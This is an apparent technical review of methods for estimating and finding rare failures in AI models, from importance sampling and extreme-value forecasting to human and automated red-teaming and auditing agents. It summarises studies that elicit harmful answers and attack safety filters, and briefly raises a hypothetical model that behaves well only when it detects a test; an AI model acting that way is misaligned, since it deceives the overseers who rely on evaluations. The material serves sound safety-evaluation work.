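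Two of the four methods used importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling calculates how much each possible input token would raise the target's score and samples the helpful ones more often, treating each position separately. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score. It can therefore find combinations, such as two tokens that matter only together.

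The other two methods estimate the event's probability without finding an input that produces it. Quadratic Logit Decomposition records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns n records into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 records would give about 4.3 billion. Gaussian Logit Difference fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then estimates the probability from the curve's tail.

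Both importance sampling methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat Gaussian Logit Difference. Gaussian Logit Difference did barely better than a constant guess. The gradient method worked better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton remained interested in the methods that lost, because importance sampling has to find at least one failing input, which makes it at least as hard as searching for an attack. They give the example of a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input that produces one particular output is practically impossible, but estimating how often that output occurs is easy because the outputs behave like random numbers.

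#### The cross-entropy method

Kim and colleagues applied importance sampling to their templated arithmetic problems. Besides the failures clustered on 2/7 and on one part of water, they found that 81% of the failures of a third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on another template involved a fruit area of 35, because the model kept getting 35 × 43 wrong. Where failures cluster like this, a program can learn the cluster from a modest number of trials. They used the cross-entropy method, an established technique for rare events:

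1. Start with a proposal Q that gives every value of every blank in the template the same chance.
2. Draw a batch of problems from Q, run the model on them and keep the ones it gets wrong.
3. For each blank, work out each value's share of those failures, multiplying every failure by its weight P/Q so that earlier changes to Q do not distort the shares.
4. Move Q a tenth of the way towards those shares. If the batch contained no failures, leave Q alone.
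5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.
6. Mix Q with the original distribution as a defence, using λ of 10%, 30% or 50%, and estimate the failure rate with the weighted formula.

Suppose a blank has 20 possible fractions, so 2/7 starts with a 5% chance, and 2/7 accounts for 82% of the failures. After one round, its chance is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 82%, or about 13%. After ten rounds, it is 55%. The method handles each blank separately, which keeps the arithmetic simple but makes it inefficient when failures depend on combinations. If a model failed only when 2/7 appeared with one particular number of balls, or 3/5 with another, sampling from Q would also produce trials with the mismatched pairs.

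Importance sampling helped most with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the fruit template, where it needed 156 times fewer trials than uniform sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval, counting the trials used to learn Q. On other templates, it reduced the number of trials by a factor of at most about 17 for any model, and many of the reductions were by a factor of between one and five. It helped very little when failures were more common and more scattered, as on a template where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time.

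The 156-fold saving also depended on how the researchers defined a failure. Each trial was a majority vote over 16 answers. On the same template, voting over eight answers gave about a threefold saving, and voting over four gave practically none. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that voting concentrates the failures. Voting probably also helps by making the outcome on each problem closer to always right or always wrong. The method is designed to draw inputs in proportion to their share of failures, which is efficient when outcomes are that consistent. It saved nothing in the 91% row above because the outcome on each input was still mostly chance.

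The paper's title refers to "five-nines" reliability, or 99.999%, which means 10 failures per million, compared with 1,000 at 99.9%. The paper calls this hundredfold difference an order of magnitude. Most of the failure rates it estimates lie between 0.01% and 0.1%. On one template, gpt-oss-20b-low failed 0.0254% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct 0.0614%, so both would score above 99.9% on a standard test even though one fails more than twice as often. Even the better of the two fails about 25 times as often as a five-nines model would. Where a model never failed, the researchers could give only an upper limit of 0.00053% for its failure rate.

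Tests of driverless cars can use the same idea, since the car's inputs include the behaviour of the vehicles around it. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at moments when these could matter, and removed the uneventful moments from the training data. They then tested a real automated car on physical tracks, surrounded by these simulated vehicles. They report that this makes evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster and keeps the estimates unbiased.

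### Sampling over outputs

Whether a language model fails on a given query also depends on chance, because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that the model fails when it answers that query once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its single most likely answer to each, and 74% harmfully at least once when it answered each request 10,000 times. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

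To estimate such a probability with fewer samples, the developer has to sample answers from another model, the proposal, that gives harmful answers more often. Each answer is then weighted by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the proposal's. This weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If the original model gives each of 100 tokens a probability 10% higher than the proposal does, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. If each probability is 10% lower, the weight is about 0.00003.

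#### An altered model as the proposal

Angell and colleagues use a version of the target model with altered internal activity and keep it close to the original in two ways. At each token, they mix its probabilities with those of the original. This is a defensive mixture, but it limits the weights much less than mixing whole answers would. If the original makes up half of the mixture, no single token's ratio can exceed 2, but a 100-token answer could in principle still have a weight of 2¹⁰⁰. They can also have the altered model write only the opening of an answer and the original finish it, so only the opening affects the weight. They choose the strength of the alteration, the mixing share and the switching point with a version of the cross-entropy method, using graded answers to a tenth of the queries.

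With 1,000 samples per query, importance sampling gave estimates that mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues say the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 are enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. Five hundred ordinary samples would usually show no failure at that rate. The comparison with 10,000 ordinary samples is also rough at that rate, because they would contain only about one failure. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording can change a query's elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how often the model will fail in use.

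#### Extending a trend

Logit-path extrapolation avoids importance weights. It combines the token probabilities of the model under test with those of a version that fails more often, in varying proportions. The developer measures the failure rate at several proportions where failures are common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to the model under test. The estimate is reliable only if the trend stays linear beyond the measured range.

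Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, refine this approach for a developer who has just trained a model to avoid a failure and wants to know how well the training worked. Their main test case is the insecure comparison of secret tokens. They trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, to use the safe function. A sample of 2,000 runs typically showed no failures either before or after this training, and it took a few hundred thousand runs to show by direct counting that the training had helped.

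ALE produces a series of proposal distributions by reversing, in varying amounts, the change that the training made. The series starts at the corrected model, passes through the uncorrected one and continues beyond it. The researchers first measure how far each distribution has moved from the uncorrected model, which requires no grading. They use these measurements to choose one point where failures should be common but not yet near their maximum, and grade 1,024 runs there. The share that fail gives the height of the line. The slope comes from the token probabilities of those failures, which show how quickly each one becomes more likely as the distribution moves.

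In the test case, 124 of the 1,024 runs (12%) failed at a point 5.5 steps from the corrected model. If the failure rate fell fivefold with each step, the corrected model would fail about once in 58,000 runs. A 10% error in the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate would change that estimate by a factor of 2.4.

Reichherzer and colleagues checked ALE against direct counts for 41 failure rates, the lowest a few in 100,000, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three. On short expressions, where a failure takes only one form, importance sampling with a graded search for the best proposal had a typical error of 19%, compared with ALE's 36%. It needed 56,100 runs, all of them graded. ALE needed nearly as many runs, 50,200, but only 14,300 had to be graded, so its main advantage is that it reduces the amount of grading.

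Failure rates were harder to estimate for whole functions, because a program can be insecure in several ways and the altered model did not always produce the same kinds of insecure code as the corrected model. In one task, the altered model reproduced none of the corrected model's 21 known failures. Importance sampling underestimated the failure rate by factors of roughly 60 to 75, while ALE overestimated it by 31%. In another task, where the altered model reproduced 12% of the known failures, ALE's estimate was about eight times too low and importance sampling was worse. Importance sampling did better where the altered model reproduced nearly all of the failures. In one such case, ALE's estimate was five times too high.

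#### Training a proposal

Methods that learn from examples of a failure cannot make progress when the failure is so rare that no examples exist. Yang and colleagues therefore train the proposal on a substitute signal. For example, the failure might be that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. Even if this has never been observed, the training can reward delete commands in general, and an exact test can then identify which runs count. A signal that is too broad wastes trials on harmless deletions, but a narrow one is more dangerous because the proposal then undersamples some routes to the failure. Those routes have the largest weights but rarely appear in a sample, so the observed weights can look stable when the estimate is badly wrong. Penalizing divergence from the original model reduces this problem but cannot recover routes that the signal does not cover.

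They tested 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. In most of the events, a particular token appeared somewhere in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. These events are very different from a failure like deleting a database, but they let the researchers calculate the true rates precisely, down to one in a billion. For events with rates between one in 10 million and one in 100 million in 50-token texts on GPT-2, about 1,100 samples estimated the rate to within a factor of ten in 95% of repetitions. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 92 million samples.

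Training each proposal takes far more computation than drawing the samples, but the method still used at least 800 times less computation than ordinary sampling for these events. For more common events, the training takes more computation than it saves. One sequence of three words occurred about once in 390 texts, and estimating its rate took 12 times fewer samples but about 59 times more computation. For sequences of this kind, the method began to save computation at a rate somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 33,000. The gains were generally smaller on Gemma-2 than on GPT-2, and smaller still when several tokens had to appear in any order.

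#### Keeping the original model

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes which answers the model finishes without changing the model itself. The model starts many answers at once, each with an equal share of the probability. At intervals, the program sorts the unfinished answers into groups, copies answers in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, keeping each group's total probability the same. Suppose 990 of 1,000 unfinished answers look ordinary and ten look as though they might turn toxic. The program could continue 500 of each. The 500 suspicious answers would still carry 1% of the probability in total, so each one that failed would add 0.002 percentage points to the estimated failure rate.

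The estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped, but it is more efficient when the answers in each group are similarly likely to end in failure. In a test where a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts, the best grouping used the model's internal activity early on and a toxicity score later. This was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, while using the toxicity score throughout was less than half as efficient and random groups were less than a fifth as efficient. Even with the best grouping, individual estimates varied by more than the rate itself, because the budget was only 14,336 samples.

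Keeping the original model helps when someone changes the definition of a failure. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling and reused the old samples. The lower threshold raised the true failure rate from 4.4 to 29 in 100,000. Two methods with proposals built for the original, stricter definition, including that of Angell and colleagues, gave estimates about 60% too low. Estimates from the groupings that used internal activity were within about 2% of the true rate.

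| Method | Access to the model | Grading or signal needed | Lowest rate checked | Reported weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method over inputs | Answers only | Known correct answers and adjustable inputs | About 1 in 10,000 | Little saving when failures are scattered |
| Altered model as proposal | Internal activity and token probabilities | Examples of the failure, a graded pilot and a graded sample | About 1 in 10,000 | More than twice the true rate for one harmful request in Liu's tests |
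| Logit-path extrapolation | Token probabilities of two models | Graded samples at several points | About 1 in 100,000 | The trend bends when failures become very common |
| ALE | Token probabilities of two versions | One graded sample and an ungraded scan | A few in 100,000 | 4 of 41 estimates off by more than a factor of three |
| Trained proposal | Weights, with the ability to train them | A substitute signal and an exact failure test | 1 in a billion | Costs more than ordinary sampling for commoner events |
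| Weighted ensemble | Ability to continue unfinished answers, plus internal activity for the best results | A failure score | About 1 in 80,000 | Worse than ordinary sampling with poor groups |

The lowest rates are not directly comparable, because the one-in-a-billion rate is for single words in short texts from small models, while the ALE rates are for insecure code from a model with eight billion parameters.

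### Using these failures for training

For training, the developer needs the failures but not their weights. In the test where half of the requests involve a secret, finding 500 failures takes 100,000 trials instead of 50 million. At one cent per trial, running and screening cost $1,000 instead of $500,000, while expert review still costs $20,000. Kim and colleagues suggest using the values their method identifies, such as the fraction 2/7, as targeted training data. If the developer wants the failures in their natural proportions, they can select examples in proportion to the weights, which corrects for the proposal's oversampling of some kinds of failure.

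All of these methods need a test for what counts as a failure. For arithmetic, the test compares the model's answer with the correct one. For insecure code, it is a program that inspects or runs the code, and for harmful answers it is usually another model. The methods therefore supply more examples of failures that someone has already defined, and do little to uncover kinds that nobody has thought of. They can also magnify a grader's mistakes, because a proposal that learns to produce whatever the grader flags will also produce harmless answers that it flags wrongly. Someone still has to confirm the failures before training on them.

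When the developer alters only the inputs, the wrong answers come from the original model, so if it gets a problem about 2/7 wrong in a test, it would probably get the same problem wrong for a user. The weighted ensemble also yields the original model's answers, but many share an opening because they began as copies of the same unfinished text. When an altered model writes the answers, it may make mistakes that the original hardly ever makes. In the whole-function tests by Reichherzer and colleagues, the altered model reproduced at least 90% of the known failures for seven of the 12 rates measured, but only 12% for one and none for two others. Training against such examples could teach the model to avoid insecure code that it would not have written, without correcting the mistakes it does make.

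A high weight means that the original model was relatively likely to write that answer, so it helps identify the more natural failures. Weights cannot be used to find failures that the altered model never produced. The researchers could measure the overlap only because they had already collected natural failures by direct sampling, in some cases from hundreds of thousands of runs. A developer who uses importance sampling to avoid those runs will not have natural failures to compare with.

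## Estimating how many failures remain

A developer needs to know roughly how many failures remain to decide whether finding more is worth the money. For example, assume the earlier prices, 200 confirmed failures per halving, and 10 million user requests a month to the coding assistant. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, the next halving costs about $208,000 and prevents 50 failures a month, so it pays for itself within a year if each failure does at least $350 of harm. At one in a million, the next halving costs about $2 million and prevents five failures a month, so each failure would have to do about $33,000 of harm. An error of a factor of ten in the estimated failure rate therefore changes the break-even harm per failure by a factor of nearly a hundred.

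### Failure modes seen only once

Suppose a test of a million requests turns up 60 failures from 25 failure modes, and the developer fixes all 25. The failures that remain come from modes that never appeared in the test. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts their combined rate at

f₁/n,

where n is the number of trials and f₁ is the number of modes that appeared exactly once. If 12 of the 25 modes appeared once, the remaining failure rate is about 12 in a million, a fifth of what it was.

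This works because a mode with rate λ per trial appears exactly once in n trials with probability about nλe^(−λn), so on average it adds λe^(−λn) to the estimate. That is also the average failure rate it leaves behind, as in Bishop and Bloomfield's bound. Unlike the bound, Good–Turing needs no guess at the total number of modes. Its standard error is about √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where f₂ is the number of modes that appeared exactly twice. If five modes appeared twice, the estimate is 12 in a million, give or take 5.

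Ecologists use the method to estimate how many animals belong to species that nobody has recorded, and software testers use it for bugs that a fuzzer has not yet triggered. It assumes that all the trials come from one distribution, that the fixes work, and that reviewers group the failures correctly. If reviewers mistake one cause for five, f₁ will be too high. The estimate is useless when a test finds no failures, because it is then zero whether the test had a hundred trials or a million.

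### Forecasting from near misses

A test without failures still contains information if the developer can measure how close each query came to causing one. Two models might both answer 1,000 queries safely, although the worst query makes one of them fail once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these elicitation probabilities to forecast how bad the worst query will be in a much larger set. Here p stands for the elicitation probability of one query, not for the overall failure rate. The method has five steps:

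1. Draw m queries and measure p for each one.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and pair each with the share of queries that score at least as high, which is 1/m for the highest, 2/m for the next, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share: log S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because high scores are rare.
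5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n would exceed.

If Q(n) is that score, its share is 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

−log n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is nearly straight on this scale.

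If a test of 1,000 queries gives a = −4.605 and b = −13.816, the score rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Exceeded by one query in | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

If the model answered each of the ten highest-scoring test queries once, there would be a 97% chance of seeing no failure at all. Yet adding up the elicitation probabilities along the line gives about six failures in 100,000 queries, three quarters of them from queries that fail less than 5% of the time. (Jones and colleagues print the last formula with −b in place of +b, a slip that would change the 19% to 99.6%.)

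#### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological agents. For each question, a Claude model wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out the answer, and the researchers calculated how likely four other models were to reply with one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of thousands on average.

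The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time, and its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead the developer to stop looking for failures too soon.

Computing the probability of a fixed sentence takes a single pass through the model, but real failures can take many forms. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key word, the researchers had to sample each query at least 100 times. Testing 1,000 queries this way takes at least 100,000 runs, enough to answer 100,000 queries once each. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as later ones, and the researchers never checked the method on a query set more than a thousand times larger than the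 test set.

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide how to spend a budget for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. The budget could buy many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Following the forecasts led to the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, and the choice therefore mattered most, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

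#### When the test misses a failure mode

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that the method tends to overestimate risk even when the tail is perfectly straight. This is partly because the highest score in a sample tends to be more extreme than its rank suggests, which tilts the line. The bias grows as the forecast extends further. In the example above, the average forecast for one query in 100,000 would be a score of about −0.04 instead of −0.5, which means an elicitation probability of 35% instead of 19%.

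The bias can reverse when the test contains no examples of a rare but severe failure mode. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to such a mode. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing it, while 100,000 queries in use will contain about ten such queries. The line then describes only the milder failures. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's illustrations, the forecast for the worst query was 35% and the true figure was 93%.

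Their remedy was to train the model so that its failures became easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a pool of queries into a small test set and a larger deployment set, used the test set to forecast failures in the deployment set, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. Without a constraint, this training often made the forecasts accurate by making the model worse, so they blocked any adjustment that would raise the risk on a query.

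They tested the method on a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which had to keep a password secret. About one prompt in 300 was an optimised attack, so the test sets usually contained none. Training with the method cut the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt about 60-fold. It also made leaks about as unlikely as direct training against them did, while changing the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations over 100 times less. In three runs on a model with eight billion parameters, the forecast error fell only 1.4-fold. The training pools included optimised attacks on other passwords, so the experiment does not show that the method helps against a failure mode that nobody has sampled.

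### The cost of being wrong

Whether a bias toward overestimating is welcome depends on what each kind of mistake costs, and the usual ways of scoring estimates handle this badly. If the true failure rate is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a tiny squared error, while its error on a logarithmic scale is infinite. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a penalty that avoids both problems. For a true probability q and an estimate r, it is

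∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = r.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how heavily underestimates are penalised relative to overestimates. If ε is negligible, α = 1.5 penalises a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate equally, and α = 2 penalises the underestimate 4.8 times as much.

The choice of α can change which method scores best. Parulekar and Liu tried a new method on Wu and Hilton's rare-token test. It starts from typical internal states of the model, keeps those closest to producing the token, varies them and repeats. If a tenth of the states pass each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million. With balanced penalties, the new method beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on two of the three models and tied on the third. With α = 2, Quadratic Logit Decomposition scored better because it tends to overestimate.

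### Stopping an audit early

Testers often choose each new case based on earlier results and stop when they have seen enough. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid for this, because someone who keeps checking the p-value will eventually get a significant result even if nothing is wrong. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) replaces the p-value with a running bet.

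Suppose a model should be at least 83% accurate on every sizeable group of inputs, and an auditor suspects that it is only 60% accurate on one group. The auditor bets on this suspicion, starting with an imaginary dollar. The auditor multiplies the total by 0.40/0.17, or 2.35, after each wrong answer and by 0.60/0.83, or 0.72, after each correct one. If the model is 83% accurate, the bet breaks even on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore switch groups at will and declare a failure as soon as the total reaches $20. If the accuracy is 60%, reaching $20 takes about 20 cases.

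Passing the model is harder, because the auditor might have found a weakness with a few more attempts. Zhou and colleagues have the auditor set a budget of cases in advance. They prove that before the budget runs out, a valid test can pass a sound model no more often than it is allowed to pass a flawed one by mistake, usually 5% of the time. A pass after the budget runs out shows only that this auditor's way of searching did not lead to a weakness. In their simulations, auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed models with a planted weakness.

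The weaknesses in these experiments each affected at least 5% of inputs. The coding assistant from the earlier sections would easily pass such an audit, because only 0.1% of requests involve a secret and it handles 99% of those correctly. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) targets rarer events by splitting each one into a chain of more common steps, and it provides an upper limit on the failure rate that stays valid if the tester stops early. It reports an average error of 2.6% on attacks against a language model, but the reference values used to measure that error were uncertain by about 28%.

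### Estimating without a failing input

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, argues that some failures are too rare for any search to find and that developers should estimate their probability from the model's internal workings. In its example, an engineering assistant does something catastrophic only if 20 internal quantities are all unusually large at once. If each is large 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. No test could find such a case, but each quantity is easy to study separately.

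The centre is particularly concerned about a model that behaves well whenever it detects a likely test. Such a model would occasionally fail to detect one, so it would be more likely than a harmless model to do serious harm on test inputs, even if the difference were far too small to see in samples. An estimate from the model's internals might reveal that difference.

The proposed method starts with a mathematical description of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, how the network transforms it. The simplest version records only the averages of the internal values and how those values vary together. In 2024 such methods had not beaten importance sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that also tracks more detailed statistics, such as skewness, and beats ordinary sampling on simple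 networks with random weights. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. With the same computation, sampling does worse than guessing zero when the probability is below one in 5,695.

If this worked on real models, the correction loop would no longer depend on finding failures, because the developer could train the model directly to reduce the estimated probability of a failure that has never occurred. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a tiny network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

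Random networks are much easier to analyse than trained ones. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make specific, complicated relationships between internal values important, and that the algorithm would need guidance on which ones to track. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* similarly objects that nobody knows how to decide which parts of a network should get the limited computation available. A reply to it says that the centre's newer plan no longer needs to solve that problem. The centre has not yet demonstrated the approach on a trained language model.

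### What a clean test can prove

Littlewood and Strigini worked out in 1993 how much confidence a long run without failures can justify. If a developer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, treating every value as equally plausible, then after n clean trials the chance that the next t trials are also clean is about

n/(n + t).

After 300,000 clean trials of the coding assistant, there is a 50% chance that the next 300,000 will include a failure. The chance of getting through 100 million trials without a failure is 0.3%.

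Littlewood and Strigini were writing about systems such as flight controls, where the requirement can be less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To have even odds that a system will run that long without failing, a developer would first need to test it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without seeing a failure. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that other evidence, such as a good record with similar software or several independently written versions of a program, could not justify claims this strong either. A developer who starts with more confidence in the system can draw a stronger conclusion from the same test, but that conclusion will then rest mostly on the initial confidence.

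## Adversarial search for failures

A developer whose tests keep finding no failures can continue sampling or switch to adversarial search. Adversarial search looks for inputs that make the model fail, without correcting for how likely those inputs are in real use. In the notation of importance sampling, the searcher looks for any input x with f(x) = 1 and ignores P(x). The searcher can be a person, a program or another AI model.

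Adversarial search, like importance sampling, makes failures more common among the trials. In importance sampling, the developer knows the probability Q(x) of drawing each trial x and can use it to estimate the real failure rate. When a person thinks up tricky requests, Q(x) is unknown, so the search can't provide that estimate. The failures it finds may also be of kinds that users rarely encounter.

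Adversarial search makes rare failures much cheaper to find. Suppose a security engineer at $60 an hour tries to make the coding assistant produce the insecure comparison. Each attempt takes five minutes, including checking the answer, and one in 20 works. A confirmed failure takes 100 minutes on average and costs $100. At the earlier prices, finding a failure through ordinary requests costs $1,040 when the failure rate is one in 100,000, and about $100,000 when it is one in 10 million. The engineer's cost stays at $100 in both cases if one attempt in 20 still works. Ordinary sampling is cheaper only when the failure rate is above about one in 6,000.

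The proviso matters, because the developer trains the model on whatever the engineer finds.

### Human searchers

For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues paid online workers to fool language models over three rounds. Given a short passage, the model had to decide whether a statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The worker got the passage and one of the three labels, and tried to write a statement that fitted the label but fooled the model. One passage described a goose running onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, which is correct, but the model answered "neither". An error counted only if at least two other people agreed with the worker's label. After each round, the team trained a stronger model on the new examples and started again.

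| Round and source of passages | Statements that exposed a confirmed error | Apparent errors that checkers confirmed | Mean tries per passage | Mean time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Wikipedia | 18.3% | 62% | 3.4 | 3.3 minutes |
| 2, Wikipedia | 8.1% | 49% | 6.4 | 5.9 minutes |
| 3, Wikipedia | 6.9% | 47% | 7.4 | 5.6 minutes |
| 3, all sources | 8.6% | 49% | 6.4 | 4.7 minutes |

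On Wikipedia passages, the workers' success rate fell by more than half and the time per confirmed error rose by about 70%. The team also raised the pay as the task got harder. Checkers confirmed a smaller share of the apparent errors, because more of them were the workers' own mistakes. Most of the change came between the first two rounds, when the team also switched to a stronger type of model and raised the limit on tries per passage from five to ten, so the new training examples were only part of the cause. In the third round, workers found errors more easily in news, fiction and other unfamiliar kinds of text.

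*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested whether failures become harder to find because the model improves or because workers run out of ideas. Over 20 rounds of 550 statements each, all about the same ten passages, one set of workers wrote against a model that never changed and another against a model that the team kept updating. The workers' success rate stayed roughly constant against the unchanging model, so they had not run out of ideas. It fell against the updated model because that model had improved.

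Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, measured the effort of finding failures in a setting closer to safety work. At Redwood Research, they built a filter to stop a story-writing model from producing any sentence in which a character gets hurt. A failure was a sentence of this kind that the filter let through. Contractors first wrote such sentences by hand. GPT-3 then paraphrased them. In the last stage, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the filter and suggested replacements. The team retrained the filter after each stage.

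Before this training, a contractor took 20 minutes on average to find a failure by hand and 13 minutes with the tool. Afterwards it took 44 minutes by hand and 26 with the tool. The training set contained 1,492 examples written by hand, 4,904 written with the tool, and 12,514 paraphrases. At the original speeds, writing the examples other than the paraphrases would take about 1,560 hours. That is a rough lower estimate of the human effort it took to double the time needed to find a failure. If the next doubling needed the same number of examples, it would take twice as many hours, because each example would take twice as long to find.

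Even at the higher figure of 26 minutes per failure, contractors searching with the tool found failures far faster than someone reading ordinary snippets would. In a test on about 100,000 ordinary snippets, the final filter let through roughly 74,000, of which two were injurious. Someone reading only those 74,000 at ten seconds each would need about 100 hours per failure. The comparison somewhat overstates the contractors' advantage, because they only had to bring the filter's injury score below 5%, while the test on ordinary snippets blocked anything above about 0.2%.

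The later failures were also milder. In a sample of ten failures against the original filter, the worst had a character losing his only hand. The worst against the final filter only implied that a character's father was dead, by placing him in the afterlife. Some of this difference may be due to who was searching, because when the researchers attacked the filter themselves, they found more blatant injuries than the contractors had. Borderline failures also take longer to confirm, so review time can rise along with search time.

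### What the examples are worth in ordinary use

Adversarial examples could be worth their higher price if models learned more from them. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested this by randomly assigning workers to write questions either to fool a model or with no model involved. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests, but worse on a varied collection of tests from other sources. For a developer who cares about ordinary use, the adversarial questions were therefore less useful despite their higher cost.

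The goose experiment suggests a milder version of the same effect. Adding all three rounds to the training data of RoBERTa, the stronger of the team's two model types, raised its accuracy on the third-round test from 22% to 44%. On MNLI, a standard test of the same skill, its accuracy rose from 90.6% to 91.0% on one half and from 90.5% to 90.6% on the other. The older model, BERT, lost about one percentage point on MNLI.

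Wallace and colleagues found a clearer benefit after their 20 rounds. Models trained on statements written against the updated model made 26% fewer errors on a test compiled by experts than models trained on statements written without a model. Many small rounds may work better than a few large ones, because the examples keep up with the model. But the experts' test also differs from ordinary traffic.

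In the story experiment, the effect on ordinary failures was too small to detect. The original and final filters each missed two of the 2,447 injurious snippets in the ordinary test. Two observed failures are compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 0.2 to 7, so the test would probably have looked the same if the training had halved or doubled the ordinary failure rate. Ziegler and colleagues showed that the training caused no large increase in ordinary failures, but they could not show that the roughly 1,560 hours of writing had prevented any.

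### Automated search

Perez, Huang and colleagues replaced the human searcher with a language model in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier marked offensive answers. With no special training, the first model wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew offensive answers. The team then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding questions that drew offensive answers, and that share rose above 40%.

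That version had largely stopped exploring, however. It kept asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Researchers call this mode collapse. The searcher repeats one thing that works because the reward is the same for the thousandth find as for the first. A penalty for straying too far from natural text reduces the problem but also lowers the success rate. The number of failures found per trial is therefore a poor measure of a search, since 500 variations on one question may expose a single failure mode.

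Automated search did not yet match people on every task. In the same year, Ziegler and colleagues tried and failed to train a language model to attack their story filter.

#### Auditing agents

Newer programs test models through whole conversations. In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, an auditor model starts from a short written instruction describing a situation. It invents a user, simulates any tools the target model tries to use, and can rewind the conversation to try something else when the target resists. A judge model then scores the conversation. For the first release, Anthropic ran 111 instructions on 14 models, and the judges picked out the most concerning conversations for people to read.

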